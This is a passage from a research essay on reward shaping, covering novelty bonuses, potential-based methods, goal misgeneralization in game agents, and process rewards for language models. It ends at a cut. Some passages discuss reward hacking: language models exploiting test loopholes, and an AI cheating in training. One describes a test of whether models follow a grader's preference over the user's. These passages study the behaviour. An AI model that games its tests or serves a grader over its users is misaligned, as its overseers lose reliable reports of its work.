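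In their box-opening experiment, the agent lived in a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the grid's corners held boxes, and their locations varied between environments. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food before it escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and left it satiated for one step. The agent used tabular Q-learning.

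The search covered 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location. In one condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The search found these rewards for the second condition:

| Agent's situation | Best reward found | Best reward for eating alone |
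|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box just opened | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward, opening a box briefly raises a hungry agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the 10,000 steps without food, so they could eat regularly as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening a box leads to food. They also tended to wait beside one box, while agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two and ate more. Agents with some other reward functions kept the boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

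An agent that opens empty boxes for half its life is still being rewarded for opening them. It appears to have box-opening as a goal, but its behavior isn't evidence that the goal would outlast the reward, and neither was the bicycle's circling.

A second experiment in the 2010 paper produced a much larger gap. The agent searched for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent planned with a learned model that ignored where the agent had already looked, so the model predicted worms where the agent had found them before. Over 10,000 steps, the agent ate 1.1 worms on average when rewarded only for eating, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random. The best reward function mostly rewarded the agent for doing things it had not done recently, with a weight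 of 0.989 against 0.147 for eating. Agents with that reward function ate 408.7 worms.

Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping could not have done this. It has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates, which wears off as the agent learns, but this agent needs to keep exploring all its life. Shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, which doesn't help if the agent's faulty model implies that the best policy is to stay stuck. As with a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, the added reward makes up for something the agent cannot work out, and an agent with perfect understanding and enough time would not need it.

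A search can also find a reward that encourages exploration only while exploring is useful. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), agents had 200 episodes to find an invisible goal and then make use of it. The learned reward encouraged them to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to return to it without exploring further.

But a reward found by search can fail outside the conditions of the search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched over four general-purpose drives and found a reward that helped PPO agents on their training tasks and on one new task. When the experiment added a reset action that the search had not included, learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

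### How novelty competes with the task

Most designers use a standard bonus instead of searching for one. A count-based bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. A curiosity bonus is the error of a network that predicts what will happen next. In random network distillation (RND), the bonus is the error of a network trained to copy a fixed random network, since that error is largest in unfamiliar states.

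A fixed potential on states gives the same reward for the same move every time, so none of these bonuses comes from one. A novelty bonus gives less as the move becomes familiar. If the bonus shrinks to zero, the agent eventually receives only the task reward, but many bonuses never disappear. Episodic bonuses, for example, reset in every episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) warns that two recent ones, E3B and NovelD, may change the optimal policy.

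The vacuum cleaner's flat shows how, with the storeroom off the hall and a discount factor of 0.9 as before. The robot starts each episode in the hall, with the bedroom door shut, and earns a bonus of 0.3 the first time it enters each other room in that episode. The dock carries no bonus. Going straight through the kitchen to the dock is worth

0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

Visiting the storeroom first delays docking by two steps but earns a second bonus:

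0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.729 × 1 ≈ 1.27

The best policy is therefore to inspect the storeroom in every episode, even after the robot has seen it thousands of times. Any bonus above about 0.21 has the same effect. The robot always docks rather than looping forever, but it docks late.

Randomness can also keep a bonus from shrinking. An agent that earns reward for prediction errors may stay in front of a "noisy TV", a screen that changes channels at random, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. RND agents show a related habit in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must explore for a long time before scoring. They seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

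However, pursuing novelty often helps with the task. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reports that agents trained only on an exploration bonus still achieved high game scores. Larger bonuses led agents to their best scores sooner but could harm their later performance. Agents with a bonus seemed to "never stop exploring".

### Turning a bonus into a potential

The 1999 theorem can cover such bonuses only if it is extended to potentials that change during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) provides this extension, which holds as long as the agent loses, on leaving a state, the same potential that it gained on reaching it. Unlike shaping with a fixed potential, this shaping is not equivalent to a set of starting estimates. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the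 2012 result to keep improving a potential throughout training, and sets the potential to zero at the end of each episode.

The designer still has to turn the bonus into a potential. Using the bonus as the potential would not work, because the robot would lose it on leaving the storeroom. Potentials on actions can even have the opposite of the intended effect. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who recommends an action by giving it a potential of 1 and everything else 0. Without discounting, the agent's shaping reward for taking that action is 0 − 1 = −1.

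Their solution was to have the agent learn the potential with a second critic, while it learns the task. This critic estimates future reward as if the bonus B were a penalty, so once it is accurate,

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average. Moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a), so the shaping reward reproduces the bonus.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus of 1 for every attempt to move right or down. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse over time as they discovered a loop, while agents with the converted bonus learned faster than agents with none. In a pole-balancing task capped at 10,000 steps, agents with the converted bonus balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 steps towards the end of training, compared with 9,511 for agents with the direct bonus and 5,115 for agents without one.

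But Behboudian and colleagues found that this conversion can change the optimal policy unless the agent corrects for the current potential. The equation above suggests why. If the shaping reward equals the bonus on average, an agent that leaves out the correction is in effect learning from the task reward plus the bonus, which the conversion was meant to avoid. The correction also explains why even good advice slowed their agents down. When advice is always positive, the learned potential becomes more and more negative. The agent then subtracts more when choosing an action than the advice added to its reward earlier, so good advice discourages the actions it recommends.

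### Fading the bonus out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative called policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), in which advice affects only the choice of actions. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls linearly to zero over C episodes. On their two-by-two grid, agents reached the optimal policy even when the advice was to move away from the goal. On the larger grid and in pole-balancing, good advice sped up learning.

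The researchers had to choose C, and the best value depended on whether the advice was good. In the small grid, they used 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't reliably choose the best value, although any finite C eventually removes the advice's influence if training continues long enough.

A bonus in the reward is harder to remove than advice of this kind. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching a new area stays in the agent's estimate of Q. In the flat, a robot trained with the bonus values the storeroom at 1.27 and the kitchen at 1.2. If the designer removes the bonus and stops training at the same time, the robot keeps visiting the storeroom before it docks.

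Further training tends to correct this error. The robot overestimates the value of the storeroom, so it keeps going there, and its estimate falls. Once the kitchen looks better, the robot goes there instead and corrects that estimate too. So the length of training after the bonus ends matters as much as how gradually the designer removes it.

### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its bonuses as usual and subtract them all at the last step of the episode. Each bonus has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step the agent has held it, so that the discounted total is zero. If the robot visits the storeroom before docking, the last step subtracts

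0.3 / 0.9³ + 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 0.745

The reward for docking is then 0.255 instead of 1, and the whole trip is worth 0.729, as it would be without bonuses. Going straight to the dock is worth 0.9, so it is still the better choice. This adjustment preserves the optimal policies for any bonus that does not depend on what the agent does later.

The method, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), works partly because the agent is slow to learn that the bonuses are worthless, since a penalty comes only at the very end of each episode. Forbes and colleagues intend this delay, so that the agent seeks novelty early in training and later gives it up wherever it conflicts with the task. If training stops before the agent has learned about the penalty, the agent may still be pursuing novelty.

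Because of the delay, the agent can also wrongly learn that places it reaches early in an episode are good and places it reaches late are bad. A normalized version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus at every step, so the final penalty averages zero.

They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a position in the same episode. Agents trained with PPO produced these results:

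| α | γ | Method | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | Plain bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | Normalized PBIM | 1.67 million | 36.4 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | No bonus | never | 634.8 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | Normalized PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

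With the larger bonus, agents that kept it took about 11 more steps per episode than agents that had to give it back. With the smaller bonus, agents that kept it learned fastest and took only about one extra step. Without normalization, PBIM never solved the task with the larger bonus, even though it has the same guarantee of preserving optimal policies.

The two versions of PBIM also differed in a cliff-walking task, where the researchers deliberately used an unsuitable bonus. Agents with plain RND or unnormalized PBIM never reached the goal, while agents with normalized PBIM did as well as agents with no bonus. Both versions of PBIM have the same guarantee, so it cannot explain why only the agents with the normalized version reached the goal.

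### Why these methods fail in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, then tried these methods on Montezuma's Revenge and found that none did better than plain RND. PBIM never scored, because its final penalty grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps before the end becomes a penalty of about 23,000.

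*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* introduced a more general method that takes each bonus back after a fixed delay instead of at the end. The shortest delay, one step, worked best in the game but still led to lower scores than plain RND (p = 0.009 with normalization and 0.031 without). A shorter delay gives the agent less time to benefit from the bonus, and a delay of zero would cancel the bonus entirely.

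The researchers also adapted PIES by gradually reducing the RND bonus in the reward to zero by halfway through training. These agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. In this game, agents rarely reach any reward without a bonus, so they have little to learn from once it is gone.

All these methods make the bonuses the agent can expect either independent of its actions or zero. Forbes and colleagues point out that preserving the optimal policies requires less than that. The bonus can favour some actions over others, provided it never makes a worse action for the task look as good as a better one. Their method, called ADOPS, uses one critic for the task reward (E) and another for the bonus (I), and calculates a limit for each action:

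X = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′)

If the action is worse for the task than the policy's average action, the method cuts any bonus above X to just below X. If the action is at least as good as average, the method raises any bonus below X to X. For a robot that currently goes straight to the dock, the limit for entering the storeroom is

X = 0.9 − 0.729 + 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.228

The bonus for the storeroom therefore falls from 0.3 to just under 0.228, and the robot just prefers to dock:

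| Treatment of the bonus | Straight to the dock | Storeroom first |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| Plain bonus | 1.200 | 1.272 |
| Bonus taken back at the end (PBIM) | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| Bonus limited for each action (ADOPS) | 1.200 | just under 1.200 |

The proof assumes exact values and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. In practice, critics are inaccurate early in training, so a version called ADOPES introduces the correction gradually. It scored higher than plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge (p = 0.038). All the ADOPS variants scored higher than PIES, with 20 runs of each. PBIM had only one run per version, but the exponential penalty explains why it failed.

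ADOPS reduces the robot's margin in favor of docking from 0.171 without a bonus to almost zero, a much smaller margin than potential-based shaping leaves. This is harmless during training because the method keeps adjusting the bonus. But if the task reward for docking fell slightly after training, a planner still using the final ADOPS bonuses would visit the storeroom first, while one using potential-based shaping would still go straight to the dock.

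### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, argue that it is odd for PBIM to take back a bonus for learning something at the end of an episode, because the agent still has the knowledge in the next one. They also note that Devlin and Kudenko's proof leaves out the episodic setting. They instead treat the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards as part of the state, which gives a larger problem called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Learning then moves the agent from one state of knowledge to another, and a learning algorithm is a policy for the BAMDP.

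The value of a state in this problem has two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its physical position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is how much its knowledge adds to that. Learning that a corridor in a maze is empty has information value because the agent need not search there again. A noisy TV provides endless new observations but has no information value if none of them help the agent earn more reward. On this account, a bonus that tracks these values poorly misleads the agent.

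The potential can now depend on the history h, with a shaping reward of γΦ(h′) − Φ(h). Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about such rewards. One is that in meta-learning, where an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn well across many problems, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best learning strategy if and only if it has this form.

The other result is that in ordinary training, if the potential has an upper limit and never falls, the best policy under the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This is because such a potential can rise noticeably only a limited number of times, after which no policy can gain much by raising it further. The number of different rooms the robot has ever entered is a potential of this kind, but the number it has entered in the current episode is not, because it falls when the next one starts.

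Prediction errors and measures of randomness rise and fall, so they don't qualify directly. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting a curiosity bonus into two potentials, one for how unfamiliar a state is to a fixed model and one for the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far. Watching a noisy TV cannot improve that accuracy forever, so the agent has no reason to keep watching.

The theory was tested in three settings. In the simplest, one of 100 levers gave a reward of 10, and the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without it and then settled on the right one. Agents with a bonus for varied recent choices kept switching between the right lever and others.

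In Mountain Car, PPO agents given a direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it ended the episode and the bonuses. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but did not help learning, perhaps because the agent lost reward every time the car rolled back. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far instead helped agents learn to reach the goal sooner.

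In the third experiment, on meta-learning, the agent had ten pulls to share between two slot-machine arms. One arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent had to discover which was which. Training included an extra reward based on how many times the agent pulled the first arm that had paid. When this count was used as a potential, agents learned a good strategy faster and ended with the best one. When it was added directly as a bonus, they learned to stay with the first arm that paid, even if it was the worse arm.

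### After the bonus has gone

The guarantees all concern the optimal policy, the best learning strategy or the policy at the end of training, not what the agent would pursue in a new situation. The experiments don't show this either. As *Never Give Up* (2020) explains, researchers typically train such agents on the task reward plus the bonus and measure their performance on the task reward alone. An agent can therefore score well whether it explores in order to succeed or succeeds because the reward happens to lie in unexplored places.

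Two of the experiments come close to testing whether a bonus changes what a trained agent values. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents with a fading bonus spent half their training without it. Their scores fell, which shows that they had come to depend on the bonus. But Forbes and colleagues measured only the score, so we can't tell whether the agents kept seeking novelty without success or stopped exploring and so no longer reached the reward.

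The slot-machine experiment is more suggestive, because only the outer algorithm received the bonus. The agent observed only the arms' payouts, yet in each new problem it stuck with the first arm that had paid, even though this reduced its task reward. A bonus can therefore produce a preference that the agent acts on without receiving the bonus at the time. But the outer algorithm was still training the agent on the bonus, and every problem was of the same kind, so the result does not show that the preference would last.

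In a direct test, researchers would train some agents with a bonus and others without, then remove the bonus and continue training until both groups did equally well. They would then put the agents in a new building where the route to the dock is in plain view and passes several unexplored rooms. If the agents that once had a bonus kept stopping to look into the rooms and the others did not, the bonus would have changed their goals. None of these papers reports such a test.

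## Game agents that pursued the wrong object without any shaping

Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the designer adds no bonus and the task reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues showed this with modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games with program-generated levels. They generally trained their agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Each agent's only input was the screen image, and its policy and critic shared the part of the network that processes it.

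### The coin, the corner and the gem

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

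An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often agents would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin a little less often, so it seems to have had some influence on their behavior.

In ordinary levels, an agent that has learned to move right behaves the same as one that has learned to head for the end wall. To distinguish the two, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going in all 114 cases. The critic, however, had learned to assign much higher values near the end of the level than elsewhere, and it did so across 950 test images whether or not a coin was visible. In a typical run its estimates peaked just before the wall, so the agent kept moving past the point where the critic's estimate was highest.

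In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went there when it was somewhere else. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In a third game, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not use location to find it. The test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the colour channel (red, green or blue) that the agent happened to use to detect the line. The study also found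 that about one agent in 500 had learned to solve a task in an unusual way.

These agents could have been repeating memorised movements, which would not count as pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether an agent was heading for a goal or following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. They applied it to artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered until it happened to cross a memorised route. The calculation is impractical for the video games, where the evidence is that the agents went competently to the wrong place in levels they had never seen.

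### Keys that were no longer useful

The example closest to shaping is a maze with keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth fetching, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it noticed the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

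The agent was never rewarded for collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest it may have pursued them anyway because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, and the two were correlated in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case. An agent earned 1 point for each apple, lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful throughout. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. An agent trained only on short episodes then collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes.

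In both cases the agent treated a means as an end. A designer can cause the same failure by rewarding the means, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that even a small such mistake can be disastrous. The proof uses an environment with three states. The agent waits in the first state and must pass through the second, which gives a reward of −1, to reach the third. The third state gives a large reward and returns the agent to the first.

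Suppose the large reward is 20 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of -1, the cycle appears to earn 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state appears to earn 1. The agent stays there and loses 1 per step by the correct reward, the worst possible result.

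A potential on the middle state would not cause this, because an agent that stays put gains no potential. But it would not prevent what happened with the keys, where the reward was already correct.

### How often the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agents far more likely to pursue it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that changing a small share of levels is not always enough. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce the agent's reward.

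Ordinary training can provably fail when few levels place the cheese away from the corner. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best may therefore produce this mouse. The proof does not establish that it will, since that depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

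Potential-based shaping leaves this problem as it was, because it does not change how far any policy falls short of the best.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. The maze with keys and chests also required about 10%. In the third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to stop the agents from pursuing the dish, and training for much longer helped only slightly.

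Their remedy is a second program that chooses training levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent earns. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the program keeps selecting levels that expose the mistake. The strongest version could edit levels and had access to the best possible return in each. It prevented most of the misgeneralization in all three mazes, even when the intended and mistaken goals called for different behavior in only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels.

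In practice, the editing program usually has to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results. When it did this in the keys and chests game, it did worse than ordinary training. The levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one contain few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return in them by chance, and the program underestimated the agent's regret.

### What shaping could change

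In all these games, the reward was correct and the optimal policies were the ones the designer wanted, but the agents still learned the wrong goals. When two goals earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on other factors, such as which features of the scene the network associates with reward. Shaping can change these associations by changing what the agent is doing just before a reward arrives, so it can change the learned goal even when it leaves the optimal policies the same.

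Suppose a designer shapes the keys-and-chests agent's reward with a potential equal to the number of keys the agent holds, set to zero at the end of the episode. The discount factor is 0.999, as in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, and opening a chest earns a reward of 1.

| Event | Reward without shaping | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a first key | 0 | 0.999 |
| Using it to open a chest | 1 | 0 |
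| Ending the episode with one spare key | 0 | −1 |

The optimal policies are unchanged, and a spare key still adds nothing to the total reward over an episode. But the agent now receives its reward when it finds a key and gets no immediate reward for opening a chest with it. Whether one expects such an agent to become more attached to keys depends on what one thinks reward does to a network.

### Three predictions

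In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent will not necessarily care about reward. On this view, reward is a signal that the learning algorithm uses to change the network. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the algorithm strengthens whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may end up caring about clean floors and not about the reward.

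One objection is that training selects agents for earning a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward, as reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun.

Turner calls reward shaping the "most prominent counterexample" to the idea that rewards represent what the designer ultimately prefers. A designer who rewards a robot for approaching the kitchen does not want it in the kitchen for its own sake. The essay does not discuss potential-based shaping, but its argument seems to apply there too. With such shaping, a reward for picking up a key would strengthen key-collecting. The agent would later lose that reward while opening a chest, so the loss might weaken chest-opening instead.

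Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that capable agents that choose actions because they expect reward will tend to outperform agents that only try to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to select the reward-seeking agents. He was talking about systems with a sophisticated understanding of the world, and he agreed that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything.

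An agent of this kind would consider the whole episode. The potential would give it no reason to collect a spare key, because the reward for collecting one would be cancelled by an equal loss later, after discounting. If the designer instead gave a direct bonus of 1 for every key and never took it back, the agent would collect useless keys for as long as it expected the bonus.

Exact policy gradients are the same with and without a potential. Picking up a key has the same advantage in both cases, so the algorithm should reinforce it by the same amount. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes a similar point about PPO. PPO's advantage estimates usually add up rewards over many steps, so the intermediate potentials cancel and do not affect learning.

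| View of training | Potential for holding keys | Direct bonus for each key |
|---|---|---|
| Reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it | More attachment to keys | More attachment to keys |
| Training selects agents that seek reward | No added interest in spare keys | Collects spare keys while it expects the bonus |
| Exact gradients ignore the potential | Little difference | May learn to collect spare keys |

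The first and last rows differ less than they seem to, because Turner later corrected the essay. The original version said that in policy-gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022, and the essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In 2023, Turner added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

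An accurate critic cancels the shaping potential, so on the corrected account the potential should strengthen key-collecting mainly while the critic is still learning.

That period could matter in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues. They set λ to 0.95, so the advantage estimates relied partly on the critic. That setting, reward normalization, and the network shared between the policy and critic can each let a shaping potential affect the policy. We should therefore expect some difference early in training, even if the exact gradients are equal. It is an open question whether that difference would still affect the agent's goal at the end of training.

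### How the predictions fare

The game experiments fit Turner's view that agents learn to pursue things that came with reward. They are weaker evidence against Christiano, because the agents were fairly simple networks that reacted to pixels and showed no sign of understanding what reward was. If anything, the CoinRun agent shows that such a network can be far from seeking reward, since it did not even stay where its own critic predicted the most reward.

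The maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide some support for Christiano's premise, because agents did abandon the wrong goal once pursuing it lost them enough reward. But a mouse that goes to the cheese wherever it is may care about cheese rather than reward. Testing this would require a maze where cheese gives no reward and something else does.

OpenAI has designed a similar test for language models. The researchers train a model on invented documents in which the grader that assigns rewards prefers one way of writing code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different one. They then check whose preference the model's code follows. Running the test on models trained with different rewards would show whether the rewards had changed how much the models follow the grader's preference.

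*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should favour agents that think about reward. In the model, more varied training makes this more likely, and enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This would help explain why agents trained on a single game show so little of it, but the result comes from the model's assumptions, not from trained networks.

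The best evidence that the order of rewards can affect an agent's final goal comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned to pursue a single object, such as a red cross. The other 96 were copies of these twelve, trained further on a second goal, which in a few cases was the same object as the first. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The researchers then had every agent choose between two objects, testing 276 pairs for 100 episodes per pair.

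Giving each object a single score was enough to predict, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. The agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to care less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the training stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

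Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the test with the yellow gem, where the agent followed colour. The reward alone does not explain which feature an agent follows.

The mazes used for these agents contained only one object at a time, so an agent that still preferred red crosses lost no reward by it. The persistence of that preference therefore does not show that a preference can survive training against it. Similarly, an agent that prefers keys loses nothing when every key is useful. If an early shaping reward creates a preference of this kind, later training may do nothing to remove it.

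The comparison with shaping is loose because Brown and Young changed the task reward between stages, which is more like giving a direct bonus and then withdrawing it than like using a potential. A potential would have to affect the agent through an inexact critic or some other approximation, and its influence could be much weaker.

### Later attempts to combine the views

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, tries to bring these views together. It treats an agent as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the agent does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training rewards. In the essay's basic model, three kinds of motivation can do equally well. An agent may seek reward or something closely tied to it, seek reward as a means to a long-term aim, or have a patchwork of narrower motives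 that together produce the rewarded behaviour. The keys-and-chests agent seems closest to the patchwork.

The model implies that potential-based shaping does not change which tendencies selection favors. A tendency to collect keys earns the same total reward with or without the potential, apart from a constant, so it is just as fit. If shaping changes the agent's goal, it must do so through what the essay calls implicit priors, such as a preference for simple motives, or through the path training takes.

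By the essay's own account, its selection model would not be very helpful if the path of training matters a lot. In its example, an AI that receives penalties early in training for a crude way of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have earned more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a related problem, in which the solution a model learns depends on the strategies it happens to explore first. Shaping is meant to change what an agent tries first, so the selection model is weakest when applied to shaping.

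A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that different motives can produce identical behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, and that this reflection could be the main influence on them.

Turner returned to the subject in December 2025, after language models had become known for exploiting loopholes in their tests. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner describes almost conceding that the 2022 essay had made some wrong predictions, then concluding that the essay was never about exploiting loopholes. That seems right, within limits. A model that games a test might want reward, or it might have learned a habit of making tests pass, much as the other agent learned to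 collect keys. If both explanations fit, cheating is weak evidence for either view.

### An experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to train matched agents with and without potential-based shaping and then compare their goals in a changed environment. The nearest is probably *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which searches for a training reward that helps simulated robots cope with altered physics. Agents trained with the reward it found did as well in new environments as in training, while agents trained with ordinary PPO did much worse there. But the study measured only how much reward the agents earned, so a low score could mean that an agent had the wrong goal or that it had the right goal but kept falling over.

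The keys-and-chests game would be a good setting for the missing experiment. One group of agents would train on the task reward alone, a second would also get a potential for holding keys, and a third would get a direct bonus for each key. A fourth would get a potential for the number of chests opened. If shaping works by changing what the agent notices, this potential should draw attention to chests. Once all the groups earned the same task reward in training, the researchers would remove the shaping, put the agents in mazes with more keys than they need, and count how many useless keys each agent collected before opening the last chest.

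If agents with the key potential collected more useless keys than unshaped agents, and agents with the chest potential collected fewer, potential-based shaping would have changed the agents' goals without changing the optimal policies. Repeating the experiment with λ = 1 and updates only at the end of each episode would show whether an inexact critic was responsible, because most of the critic's errors cancel under those settings. The researchers would need many runs for each group, because agents trained on the same reward can differ even without shaping.

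## Language models paid for each reasoning step

In the keys-and-chests game, a designer could speed up learning by rewarding the agent for picking up keys. Similarly, developers who train language models on maths problems can reward the steps that lead to the final answer as well as the answer itself, which a program can check.

### An answer as a series of moves

A language model writes one token at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a whole reasoning step, such as a line of algebra, as one action. The task reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

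This reward is sparse. A model that reasons well for nine steps and makes a mistake on the tenth gets the same 0 as a model that writes nonsense. Developers can also reward individual steps by using a process reward model, a second neural network that scores each step by whether the solution is correct so far. People can label its training examples by hand, but Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled theirs automatically. A language model wrote eight continuations from each step of a sample solution, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer.

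With labels like these, the score roughly estimates whether the model can still succeed from where it is, as a good potential should. But the simplest way to use the score is to give it as a reward at every step, which is like rewarding the robot vacuum cleaner for each moment it spends in the kitchen.

### Padding for reward

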